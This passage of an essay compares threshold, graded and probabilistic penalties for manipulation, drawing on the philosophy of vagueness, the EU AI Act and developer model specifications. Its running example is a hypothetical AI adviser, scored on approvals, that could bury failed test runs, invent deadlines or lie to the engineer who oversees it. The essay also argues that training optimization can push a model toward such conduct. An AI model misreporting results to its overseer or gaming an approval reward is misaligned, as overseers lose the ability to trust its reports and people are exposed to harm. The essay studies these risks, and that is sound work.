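# Graded and probabilistic penalties as alternatives to threshold prohibitions on manipulation

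## What a prohibition on manipulation forbids and what a graded penalty would change

A prohibition on manipulation is a rule against influencing people in ways that bypass their judgment or exploit its weaknesses. Legislators write such rules for companies, online platforms for their users, and AI developers for their models. These rules are usually threshold prohibitions, which impose no penalty on conduct up to a line and the full penalty on conduct beyond it. But legitimate influence shades into manipulation gradually, and nobody has found the point where one becomes the other. Graded and probabilistic penalties both avoid this sudden jump in penalty. A graded penalty increases with how manipulative the conduct is. A probabilistic penalty has a fixed size, but the chance of incurring it increases, for example with the share of raters who object.

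### Influence that gets around judgment

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten tactics a person might try after honest reasons have failed, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, guilt trips and making the other person doubt their own judgment. It is easy to see why people call these tactics manipulation, but much harder to say what they have in common, and no definition is generally accepted.

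One family of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for instance, define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits subliminal advertising, at least as popularly imagined, but not nagging or guilt trips, which the target is almost certain to notice. Theorists can loosen the definition to cover any non-rational influence, but then it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing well for an interview.

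Other theorists treat manipulation as trickery. The manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion or excessive guilt. Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example. This account again leaves out peer pressure and nagging, which need not mislead anyone. Theories that treat manipulation as pressure cover those cases. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it, intimidated but unconvinced. Pressure theories don't cover pure misdirection, though most of their defenders claim only that some manipulation is pressure. Joel Rudinow and others join the accounts with an "or", which covers more cases but doesn't explain why one word should apply to them all.

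Disagreement of this sort is a problem for anyone drafting a rule, but vagueness is a separate problem. Even if everyone accepted the pressure theory, they would still have to decide how much pressure is too much. Joel Feinberg arranged the ways of getting someone to act on a spectrum from outright compulsion to simple requests. He placed the boundary between forcing someone to act and merely getting them to act "somewhere in the manipulation or persuasion part of the scale", but did not specify where.

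### A series of messages with no first manipulative step

For example, an AI system might advise the engineer who oversees it. The system has tested a change to a company's payment software and needs her approval to install it. The change would cut running costs by about 8 percent, but three of twenty test runs failed and nobody knows why. A week's delay would cost almost nothing. The developer's training process gives the system a higher score whenever the engineer approves.

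The adviser could report all of this plainly, in order of importance. It could use selective emphasis by leading with the saving and the seventeen successful runs and leaving the failures to an appendix. It could create false urgency by adding that she has to decide tonight, when next week would do as well. Or it could deceive her by writing that all twenty runs succeeded.

Small changes can fill the gaps between these messages. The adviser could put the saving first and change nothing else. It could then move the failures from the second sentence to the third, and later to the last; write "did not complete" instead of "failed"; drop the remark that nobody knows the cause; and move all mention of the failures to a footnote, then to the appendix. It could approach false urgency by changing "when convenient" to "soon", then to "this week", "today" and "tonight". One could build a hundred such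 steps, each so slight that a reader comparing two neighbouring messages would not call one manipulative and the other innocent.

Number the messages from 0, the plain report, to 100, the lie. An argument then runs as follows.

1. Message 0 is not manipulative.
2. For every *n* from 0 to 99, if message *n* is not manipulative, then message *n* + 1 is not manipulative either.
3. Therefore message 100 is not manipulative.

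This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Here the starting point is plainly true, the conclusion is plainly false, and the reasoning is valid, so step 2 must be false. But in classical logic, denying step 2 means that for some particular *n*, message *n* is innocent and message *n* + 1 is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reaches the same awkward choice using the word "child" and a person who grows one day older at each step. The logician George Boolos observed that step 2 also has absurd consequences of its own (if the plain report is innocent, so is the lie), so one can be quite certain that it is false without knowing where it fails.

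The messages in the middle are borderline cases, to which "manipulative" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A word is vague to the extent that it has such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases that are borderline only relative to a method of inquiry from absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle. The engineer may not know whether tonight's deadline is real, but an auditor can find out by checking the release calendar, so that case is only relatively borderline. In an absolute case, an auditor might have every log and know exactly why the adviser's message put the failures in a footnote, and still be unable to say whether the footnote was manipulative. The distinction matters for enforcement because better monitoring reduces only the number of relative cases.

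A rule-maker can stipulate a line by declaring that leaving any failed test out of the first paragraph counts as manipulation. That would settle the rule without showing what "manipulation" means. It may still be a sensible decision if the line is simple and respects the clear cases on both sides, but the messages on either side of the line would still differ by no more than a sentence. One response to the paradox is to let "manipulative" apply to a degree, from 0 to 1, and this idea makes a graded penalty conceivable.

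### The threshold in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act is a threshold prohibition on manipulation. It forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that meets all four conditions in the article. The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". These must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must thereby take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

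Every one of these conditions except the counterfactual one contains a word of degree or needs one to apply it. "Materially", "appreciably", "reasonably likely" and "significant" all have borderline cases, so the Act adds four vague terms to one that was already vague. The conditions also make the prohibition depend on more than whether a message is manipulative. If the adviser lies about the test runs and the worst that could follow is an hour of slow payments, the message is no less manipulative, but the harm is probably too small for Article 5(1)(a). The same lie about software that runs a hospital's infusion pumps would be a strong candidate for prohibition.

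Legislators amended Article 5 in the summer of 2026 without touching this provision. Through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, together with two paragraphs that define the reach of those bans. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. Point (a) stands in its old wording in the marked-up text that another firm prepared, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). (The added points also speak of systems that "manipulate" images, which is the other sense of the word, and has nothing to do with influencing anyone's decisions.)

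The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that Article 5 requires each case to be assessed on its own facts. One example in the Commission's guidelines resembles the adviser. A general-purpose chatbot might use manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, and the Commission expects its provider to build in safeguards, user control and suitable information before releasing it on the market.

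The guidelines also explain that a company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must set the amount by the criteria in Article 99(7) of the Act, which include the gravity and duration of the infringement, the number of people affected and whether the offender acted on purpose. So the law already grades penalties, but only after a company has crossed the threshold. A minor violation may draw a small fine, which makes the jump in consequences at the threshold smaller than the maximum fines suggest. There is still a jump, because a prohibited system may not be sold or used at all.

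The European Commission reasons that authorities should interpret the prohibitions in Article 5 narrowly because violations bring the highest fines. This is a familiar and defensible legal principle, but it means that the severity of the penalty widens the range of conduct that Article 5(1)(a) leaves unpenalized. A penalty that started near zero would give authorities less reason to be cautious about applying it to mild cases.

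Consumer protection and data protection law still apply to conduct that Article 5 does not prohibit, and a system that escapes the prohibition may still count as high-risk and carry other duties. Authorities have had the power to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported in early 2026 that none had announced an action under it. A penalty's deterrent effect depends on its expected size, which is the amount multiplied by the probability that authorities impose it, and for this prohibition that probability is still unknown.

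### What two developers tell their models

AI developers write their own rules for how models may influence people. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of intended model behaviour, prohibited models from ever steering a user in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Steering included psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and permits appeals to emotion or self-interest only where they are accurate and relevant. It adds, as a test, that if the model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

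The two texts would apply to the adviser at somewhat different points. OpenAI's explicitly covers selective emphasis, but only when it serves the model's own agenda. Anthropic's test is whether the adviser could comfortably add, "I put the failures in the appendix because you were less likely to read them there." Under both, it is arguable whether a message that merely opens with the good news is a breach. Neither document sets a penalty for a breach or a scale for its seriousness. Developers make those choices later, when they turn the text into scores for training, and a developer who asks graders for a yes or no gets a threshold, whatever the spirit of the document.

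### Three penalty designs

The designs are easiest to compare with some notation. Let *x* be the degree to which an act is manipulative, from 0 to 1.

- A threshold prohibition sets a line *t* and a penalty *P*. The actor pays nothing if *x* is at or below *t*, and pays *P* if *x* is above it.
- A graded penalty is a function *f*(*x*) that starts at zero and rises with *x*.
- A probabilistic penalty keeps the size *P* fixed, but the actor incurs it with a probability *q*(*x*) that rises with *x*. The expected penalty is *P* × *q*(*x*).

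One way to run the probabilistic design is to draw one rater at random from a panel, ask whether the act was manipulative, and impose the penalty if the rater says yes. The probability of a penalty then equals the objection share, the fraction of raters who would judge the act manipulative. If 30 of 100 raters would object, the actor has a 30 percent chance of receiving the penalty *P*.

The table applies the designs to the adviser's four messages, with a penalty of 100 points and a threshold of 0.5. The degrees of manipulation are made up, and whether anyone could measure them is a separate question.

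| Message | Assumed degree | Threshold prohibition | Graded penalty | Probabilistic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0 | 0 | 0 | no chance of 100 |
| Selective emphasis | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | 30% chance of 100 |
| False urgency | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 60% chance of 100 |
| Deceit | 1 | 100 | 100 | certain 100 |

With these numbers, the graded penalty is harsher than the threshold prohibition below the line and more lenient above it. The penalty for selective emphasis rises from 0 to 30, and the penalty for false urgency falls from 100 to 60. One objection is that every summary is selective, so penalizing selection may discourage honest brevity as well as slanted emphasis. Another is that a lower penalty for false urgency may appear to permit it. A defender of grading can reply that under the threshold prohibition, a message at 0.49 and a message at 0.51 differ by the entire penalty.

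The graded and probabilistic columns have the same average penalty, since 30 points and a 30 percent chance of 100 points have the same expected value. They differ in the penalty an adviser receives in a given case and in how precise the judge must be. Under a graded penalty, the judge must assign a number to every act. In the lottery, a randomly chosen rater only has to answer yes or no, and the chance of a penalty is graded because raters disagree. Threshold prohibitions also involve chance, because no authority catches every breach, but the probabilistic design makes the chance of a penalty rise with the degree of manipulation.

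The case against the threshold rests largely on the effects of optimization, meaning any process that tries variants of conduct and keeps those that score best. A marketing team that tests two versions of a page does this, and so does reinforcement learning, the training method that adjusts a model toward outputs with higher rewards. Variants below the threshold all go unpunished, so the process selects among them by gain alone. If the gain grows with the degree of manipulation, the process settles on the most manipulative variant still below the threshold, or goes past it if the gain there exceeds the penalty. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the adviser containing anything like a plan to mislead the engineer, if messages that made the failures a little harder to notice won approval a little more often.

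### How much influence can be worth

All of this depends on the gain being large enough to matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

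The conversations also changed what people did. In the last experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers went back to participants in the opinion studies five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The difference in giving was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading is a serious limit for many purposes, such as winning a distant election, but it matters less to an adviser that needs an approval tonight, because the engineer's signature remains in force after her enthusiasm wears off.

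These figures show that influence as such can be worth a great deal, but they do not measure the gain from manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the systems to persuade by supplying information, which is about as close to rational persuasion as a persuader gets, and they did not compare more manipulative messages with less manipulative ones. The figures therefore do not show that the gain keeps rising along the series from the plain report to the lie.

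Some of their findings bear on the middle of that series. An unconstrained AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. One held to human speed and message length made about 12 and lost its advantage over coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. These are correlations, and the researchers say they cannot tell why more claims persuade better. Still, a process that rewarded only persuasion would have done little here to favour accuracy, and the audience's suspicions would have done little to correct that.

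Flooding someone with claims is a borderline case of manipulation. Each claim, taken alone, looks like a reason, but thirty-seven in fifteen minutes may be more than anyone can weigh, and the persuader chooses which thirty-seven to present. A threshold prohibition has to either forbid or allow the whole practice. A graded scheme could penalize it to some degree without settling whether it is manipulative, but only if two further questions have good answers.

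A graded penalty may replace an unclear line with an unclear number. If nobody can say where manipulation begins, it is not obvious that anybody can say whether a message is manipulative to degree 0.3 or 0.4. A graded penalty may also fail to deter borderline manipulation. A penalty of thirty points for selective emphasis will deter an adviser that gains twenty points from it, but not one that gains fifty. A smooth penalty can therefore remove the jump in the penalty at the threshold and still leave some partly manipulative conduct better rewarded than a plain report.

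## Theories on which an act can be manipulative to a degree

Measuring how manipulative a message is requires knowing what quantity to measure. Logicians and philosophers have proposed several, and some of them lead to different penalties for the same message.

### Four quantities behind one score

Suppose a reviewer scores one of the adviser's messages 0.3 for manipulation. She may mean that it contains a modest amount of some ingredient of manipulation, such as omission or pressure. She may mean that the sentence "this message is manipulative" is true only to a limited extent. She may think there is a 30 percent chance that the message is manipulative, because she has not checked whether the deadline in it is real. Or she may mean that it is manipulative but does little harm.

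The amount of an ingredient, such as deception or pressure, is easy to confuse with the degree to which a description is true, but the degree of truth rises with the amount only across the borderline cases. A man of 2.10 metres is taller than a man of 2.00 metres, but "he is tall" is completely true of both. Likewise, a report with ten false statements contains more deception than a report with one, but "this report is deceptive" is completely true of each. Below the borderline cases, adding "please" to a request may put slightly more pressure on the reader without making it even slightly true that the request is manipulative.

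Harm varies independently of both, which is why the same lie matters much more for infusion pumps than for payments. The adviser clearly manipulates the engineer if he gets her to accept a grey icon by falsely telling her that her manager has already chosen it, but the choice of icon has almost no consequences. A report about the pumps that moves three failed tests to a footnote is a much more doubtful case of manipulation, but it could lead to someone's death. A reviewer using a single scale could easily score both cases at 0.3.

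It seems best to use each quantity for a separate purpose. The maximum penalty can depend on the harm an act does or risks and on the amount of deception or pressure involved. The degree to which "manipulative" is true of the act can then set the fraction of the maximum that applies, and probability can be left to the rules of evidence. If the penalty depended on that degree alone, someone who had told one clear lie would face no greater penalty for telling nine more. If the maximum is 5 points for the lie about the icon and 1,000 for the footnote about the pumps, the lie receives the full 5 points, and the footnote, if it is manipulative to degree 0.3, receives 300.

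A rule against manipulation should not base its penalties on harm alone. An adviser might honestly report every failed test, but the engineer might approve the software anyway and the pumps might break down. The harm would be severe, but the rule should impose no penalty because the adviser manipulated no one.

### Truth between 0 and 1

In ordinary set theory, an act is either in the set of manipulative acts or outside it. In 1965 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed fuzzy sets, in which the degree of membership is a number from 0 to 1. The computer scientist Joseph Goguen and the philosopher Kenton Machina applied this idea to reasoning with vague words. If a message belongs to the set of manipulative acts to degree 0.3, then "this message is manipulative" is true to degree 0.3. Logics with a truth value for every number from 0 to 1 are called continuum-valued. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz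 devised one decades before Zadeh's proposal.

Such a logic needs rules for compound sentences. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, gives the most common ones for "and", "or" and "if", to which one can add the usual rule for "not":

- "Not A" is true to degree 1 minus the degree of A.
- "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two.
- "A or B" is as true as the more true of the two.
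- "If A then B" is true to degree 1 minus the amount by which B falls below A, and is completely true if B is at least as true as A.

Smith's *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008) is the fullest recent philosophical defence of this approach. Smith defines vagueness in terms of closeness, the principle that if two things are very similar in the respects that matter to a vague word, then applying the word to each gives sentences that are very similar in respect of truth. He contrasts this with tolerance, the stronger principle that the two sentences must have exactly the same truth status. People often act as if they believed tolerance, which is why the sorites paradox is so persuasive.

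Closeness gives the complaint about the jump at a threshold a basis in the meaning of vague words. Anyone who rejects degrees of truth will find the definition circular, because "very similar in respect of truth" already assumes them. Fermüller (2010), in a review that shares the title of Smith's book, *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, considers this charge of circularity and replies that the definition is the core of Smith's own theory, which should be judged as a whole against its rivals. That seems fair, but it means closeness alone cannot persuade someone who believes in a sharp line.

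### A hundred steps at 0.99

The paradox in the adviser's messages ran from message 0, the plain report, to message 100, the lie. We can call a message innocent if it is not manipulative, and treat "message *n* is innocent" as true to degree 1 − *n*/100. Message 0 is then completely innocent, message 30 is innocent to degree 0.7, and the lie is innocent to degree 0. In each of the hundred conditionals, "if message *n* is innocent, then message *n* + 1 is innocent", the second part is 0.01 less true than the first, so by the rule for "if" each conditional is true to degree 0.99.

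The argument applies modus ponens a hundred times, inferring B from A and "if A then B". If A is true to degree *a* and the conditional to degree *c*, the rule for "if" guarantees only that B is true to degree *a* + *c* − 1. So every step can lose 0.01:

- After 1 step, "message 1 is innocent" is true at least to degree 0.99.
- After 10 steps, the guaranteed degree is 0.90.
- After 50 steps, it is 0.50.
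- After 100 steps, it is 0.

No single step is at fault. Little truth is lost over the first two or three steps, but all of it is gone by the hundredth. The general premise, step 2 of the paradox, is as true as its least true instance, which is again 0.99. On this theory, the premise is so hard to reject because it is very nearly true.

Goguen used multiplication instead. On his rule, when B is less true than A, the degree of truth of "if A then B" is B's degree divided by A's, so each use of modus ponens multiplies the degrees. A hundred conditionals at 0.99 then imply that the lie is innocent to a degree of at least 0.99^100, or about 0.37. But the lie isn't innocent at all, so anyone who adopts Goguen's rule must hold that at least one of the conditionals is true to a degree below 0.99. If innocence declines evenly, the step from message 98 to message 99 is true only to degree 0.5, and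 the last step is completely false.

### Degrees that behave like probabilities

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington also assigns numbers to vague sentences, but hers obey the laws of probability. She calls them verities and describes them as degrees of closeness to clear truth. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the conditional verity of B given A, which is the verity B would have if one decided to count A as definitely true.

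For example, suppose "message 30 is manipulative" has verity 0.3 and "message 40 is manipulative" has verity 0.4. If we decide to count message 30 as manipulative, we must also count message 40, which is worse, so message 40's conditional verity is 1. Deciding to count message 40 doesn't settle whether message 30 is manipulative, but it raises message 30's verity from 0.3 to 0.75. Whichever message we start with, "both messages are manipulative" has verity 0.3.

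*Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning* (Keefe 2021) explains how Edgington applies this to the sorites by comparing it with the preface paradox. A careful author believes every sentence in her book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. This is reasonable, because many small doubts can add up to a large one. In probability theory, the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the improbabilities of its premises, so ten premises that each have a probability of 0.9 can lead to a conclusion with a probability of 0. Edgington shows that verities have the same property.

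In the adviser's case, each conditional can be read as denying that message *n* is innocent while message *n* + 1 is manipulative. If innocence again declines evenly, each denial has verity 0.99, which is 0.01 short of clear truth. The hundred shortfalls add up to 1, enough to make the conclusion clearly false.

So far this resembles the fuzzy solution, but on Edgington's theory the general premise has verity 0, whereas the fuzzy logician's rules make it true to degree 0.99. Keefe objects that people find the general premise compelling, and that they can't be responding to its being nearly true if it is clearly false. Edgington treats the long argument, with its many separate conditionals, as the basic form of the paradox, but Keefe points out that hardly anyone has considered the conditional about message 57 separately. People accept it because they think such a small change could never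 make the difference, which is already a reason to accept the general premise.

Decock and Douven (2017) say that Edgington does not explain what determines verities or why they should behave like probabilities, and suggest that verities derive from how concepts relate to one another in a conceptual space.

Supervaluationists have a more concrete source for similar numbers, the different ways of making a vague word precise. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, meaning every admissible way of making its words completely precise. A precisification is admissible if it respects the clear cases and the logical relations between words. On some admissible precisifications, the messages in the middle are manipulative, and on others they are not, so it is neither true nor false that they are manipulative.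 Step 2 of the paradox is false because there is a line somewhere on every admissible precisification, even though it is not at the same *n* on all of them.

Supervaluationism has no degrees of truth, but one can add a measure by counting the precisifications on which a sentence is true, as David Lewis and Hans Kamp suggested in the 1970s. Suppose there are ten equally weighted admissible lines, just after messages 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. Message 30 is past three of them, so its degree is 0.3, and message 60 is past six, which gives 0.6. Keefe, who favours supervaluationism, accepts that this measure is sometimes useful but denies that it measures truth. For her, a sentence that holds on three lines out of ten is neither true nor false, rather than true to degree 0.3. Someone setting a penalty could use the number on either interpretation, but would still have to decide which lines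 are admissible and whether they all deserve equal weight.

### How the choice of logic changes the penalty

Many rules have several conditions. Suppose a rule forbids messages that are both deceptive and pressuring, with a maximum penalty of 20 points. The adviser writes, "The important tests passed, and the team would like your answer tonight." Calling only the successful tests important is deceptive to degree 0.6, and asking for an answer "tonight" is pressuring to degree 0.5. The degree to which the message falls under the rule, and so the penalty, depends on how these two numbers are combined.

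Fuzzy logicians have more than one rule for "and". The minimum rule takes the lower degree, and the product rule multiplies the two. The Łukasiewicz rule adds them and subtracts 1, with a floor of 0. The matching rules for "or" are, in the same order, the higher degree, the sum minus the product, and the sum capped at 1. Fermüller explains that mathematicians working on fuzzy logic treat different functions as equally legitimate models of different uses of "and". When a penalty depends on the result, however, the choice of rule can change the penalty fivefold.

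| Rule | Deceptive and pressuring | Penalty | Deceptive or pressuring | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (maximum for "or") | 0.5 | 10 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Product | 0.3 | 6 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

Which rule is strictest depends on how a prohibition joins its conditions. The Łukasiewicz rule is the most lenient when they are joined with "and" and the harshest when they are joined with "or". Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act uses both, since it refers to "manipulative or deceptive" techniques and adds further conditions that must all hold. If a legislature graded the article's four conditions, and a system met one fully and the other three to degree 0.8, a maximum fine of 35 million euros would fall to 28 million under the minimum rule, about 18 million under the product rule and 14 million under the Łukasiewicz rule.

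The measure over admissible boundaries shows that the three rules for "and" amount to different assumptions about how the meanings of "deceptive" and "pressuring" are connected. Suppose there are ten admissible ways of making both words precise, and the message is deceptive on six of them and pressuring on five. If it is deceptive on every one on which it is pressuring, the overlap is five and the penalty is 10. If it tends to be deceptive on those on which it is not pressuring, the overlap may be only one, which gives a penalty of 2. If there is no connection, the overlap is three and the penalty is 6.

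This is a good reason to prefer a probabilistic structure when a rule has several conditions. Those who apply the rule can at least discuss how its words are connected, whereas a fixed function determines the connection in advance. However, they need an additional number, the overlap or the conditional verity, and Keefe doubts that conditional verity makes good sense outside simple cases like messages 30 and 40.

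### Contradictions that are half true

The most persistent objection to fuzzy theories is that no single function of the parts' degrees of truth gives the right answers for "and". Fine imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because the colours exclude each other. "The blob is pink and pink" is equivalent to "the blob is pink", so it is indefinite. Both conjunctions have indefinite parts, but only the first is false. The truth value of a conjunction therefore depends on more than the truth values of its parts. Fine calls such logical relations among borderline cases penumbral connections, and argues that theories with degrees of truth cannot account for them either.

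Suppose the maximum penalty is 20 points and a message is pressuring to degree 0.5, so "not pressuring" is also true to degree 0.5. A badly drafted prohibition might require a message to be pressuring twice, once in each of two clauses. The repetition should not change the penalty, which should be 10. The minimum rule gives 10, but the product rule gives 5 and the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0. Another prohibition might forbid messages that are both pressuring and not pressuring. No message could break it, so the penalty should be 0. The Łukasiewicz rule gives 0, but the product rule gives 5 and the minimum rule gives 10. No function from two degrees to one can get both cases right, because the inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 in each but the correct penalties differ.

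Timothy Williamson and Keefe have raised similar objections. In one of Keefe's examples, Tim and Tek are both borderline tall, and Tim is slightly taller. "Tek is tall and Tim is not" must be false, since anyone who counts Tek as tall must count Tim as tall too. The minimum rule makes it about half true, whereas Edgington's theory correctly gives it verity 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone unwilling to call a borderline man "tall" or "of average height" may confidently say that he is one or the other. But if "or" takes the higher of two degrees, this hedged statement may be no truer than one of the two claims the speaker was unwilling to make.

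Smith has answered these objections. Many rest only on the intuition that certain sentences are plainly true or plainly false, and other people report different intuitions. Experiments have also found that speakers disagree over compound sentences about borderline cases. Smith suspects that knowing how to use a word does not equip speakers to judge such sentences, which would make their judgments poor evidence about meaning. He also notes that fuzzy logic is not limited to the minimum rule. Under the Łukasiewicz rules, a contradiction is always completely false, and "A or not A" is always completely true.

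On its own, that last point does not answer Fine's argument, which concerns two conjunctions at once. A fuzzy logician can answer it by allowing two meanings of "and", one for each case, but whoever drafts the rule would then have to specify which one is meant. Smith's suspicion about competence may be a good defence of a theory of ordinary language, but it creates a problem for anyone setting penalties. If someone can know what "deceptive and pressuring" means without knowing how far it applies to the adviser's message, then the meaning of the prohibition does not determine whether the penalty is 2 points or 10.

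Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, another review of the book, finds a tension in Smith's theory. Smith defines logical consequence so that his logic matches classical logic, in which people should reject contradictions outright. But he also thinks a person's confidence in a sentence should match its known degree of truth. If "message 50 is manipulative" is half true, so is "message 50 is manipulative and not manipulative", so people should be 0.5 confident in that contradiction. Williams finds this implausible and recommends degrees based on precisifications.

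He also observes that one can do a lot with degrees for simple sentences alone, without any rule for combining them. For example, if the designer of a penalty has reviewers judge directly how manipulative a message is, nobody has to combine a score for deception with a score for pressure, and the choice of logic does not affect the penalty. Similarly, a prohibition with several conditions could ask for a single judgment on whether a case falls under it as a whole. The drawback is that reviewers would combine the factors themselves, without having to show how.

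### If there is a hidden line

Epistemicists reject degrees of truth. They hold that exactly one of the adviser's messages is the first manipulative one, and that nobody can find out which. According to Williamson, where such a line falls depends on how speakers in general use the word, in ways too complicated to trace. Knowledge also requires a margin for error. If someone knows that message 20 is innocent, message 21 must be innocent too, because otherwise they would be right about message 20 only by luck. So nobody can know that the last innocent message is innocent.

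On this view, a degree can only be a credence, a person's confidence that a message is past the line. If the person thinks the line is equally likely to be at any of the hundred steps, their credence is 0.01 for each step and 0.3 that message 30 is past the line. Each conditional in the paradox has a probability of 0.99, and the probability that all of them are true is 0. These numbers are the same as Edgington's, but on this view they measure ignorance of where the line is.

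Many philosophers find it incredible that a vague term has a sharp but hidden boundary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Hartry Field denies that a rational man can be afraid of having just passed the threshold into old age. Lawyers do worry that a message has just crossed the line into manipulation, but they usually fear the line a court will draw rather than a hidden line that already exists.

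Suppose a manipulative message deserves a penalty of 100 points and an innocent one deserves none. If degrees of truth exist and message 30 is manipulative to degree 0.3, a penalty of 30 points may be exactly what it deserves. But if epistemicism is right and there is a hidden line between manipulative and innocent messages, 30 points is certainly wrong, because it is 30 too many if the message is innocent and 70 too few if it is manipulative.

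Whether a penalty of 30 is still a good compromise depends on how one weighs errors. If an error twice as large is twice as bad, a penalty of 30 has an expected error of 42 points (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70), while no penalty has an expected error of 30. The best policy is then to impose the full penalty when the credence exceeds 0.5 and no penalty otherwise. If the badness of an error grows with the square of its size, the best penalty is exactly 30 points. A lottery with a 30 percent chance of a 100-point penalty has the same expected error as a certain penalty of 30, but does worse if errors are squared.

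Criminal courts acquit a defendant when they are only 30 percent confident of guilt, rather than imposing 30 percent of the sentence, because they consider it much worse to punish an innocent person than to release a guilty one. An epistemicist who applies this reasoning to manipulation will prefer to penalize an act only when credence that it is manipulative reaches a threshold, perhaps 0.9 or higher, and will leave most borderline conduct unpunished. But an epistemicist who cares about deterrence rather than desert can accept the graded penalty, since an adviser deciding what to write faces the same schedule of penalties whether or not there is a hidden boundary between manipulative and non-manipulative acts.

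### Combining uncertainty with vagueness

A reviewer often has to apply a vague word while unsure of the facts. Smith proposes that the reviewer's degree of belief should then be the expected truth value, which is the average of the possible degrees of truth, weighted by their probabilities. Keefe illustrates this with a man whose height is uncertain. If there is a probability of 0.8 that "tall" is true of him to degree *d*₁, and 0.2 that it is true of him to degree *d*₂, one's degree of belief that he is tall should be 0.8 × *d*₁ + 0.2 × *d*₂. The expected truth value is an ordinary probability when there is no vagueness, and the degree of truth when there is no uncertainty.

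For example, the adviser may have asked for an answer "today". The reviewer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the adviser had a real scheduling reason, which would make the message manipulative to degree 0.2, and a 20 percent chance that it invented the deadline, which would make the message manipulative to degree 0.9. The expected truth value is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.34.

Imposing 34 points out of 100 on this basis would be a mistake when the reviewer could look at the release calendar. An adviser would receive 34 points whether its deadline was real or invented, instead of 20 for a real one and 90 for an invented one, so the penalty would give it no reason to avoid inventing deadlines. If the reviewer checks the calendar, inventing a deadline adds 70 points to the penalty. But in an absolute borderline case, there is nothing further to check.

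*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* argues more generally against combining the two in this way. Two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief can still make different decisions because their beliefs contain different mixtures of uncertainty and vagueness. Smith wants a single number because a person can have only one strength of tendency to act in given circumstances. Someone who meets a barking dog, for example, cannot back away slowly and run away screaming at the same time. Keefe replies that a single action does not show that a single number produced it.

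She also objects that Smith's formula combines a person's own probabilities with objective degrees of truth. Two people who know a man's exact height would have to believe to the same degree that he is tall, even if one uses "tall" more generously. Likewise, two reviewers who had read the same message and knew all the same facts could not differ about how manipulative it was without departing from the formula. Reviewers do differ in such cases, and a theory of their beliefs has to allow for it.

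Even if everyone agreed on the degree to which it is true that an act is manipulative, that degree would not determine the size of the penalty. Keefe adapts an example of Edgington's in which someone wants coffee but has no desire for a drink halfway between coffee and tea. In other cases, a person may accept things close to the clear cases but quickly lose interest in things further from them. Both patterns can be rational. Similarly, a legislature could agree that a message is manipulative to degree 0.5 and reasonably impose half the maximum penalty, a tenth of it, or none.

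## Whether vagueness returns as doubt about the degrees

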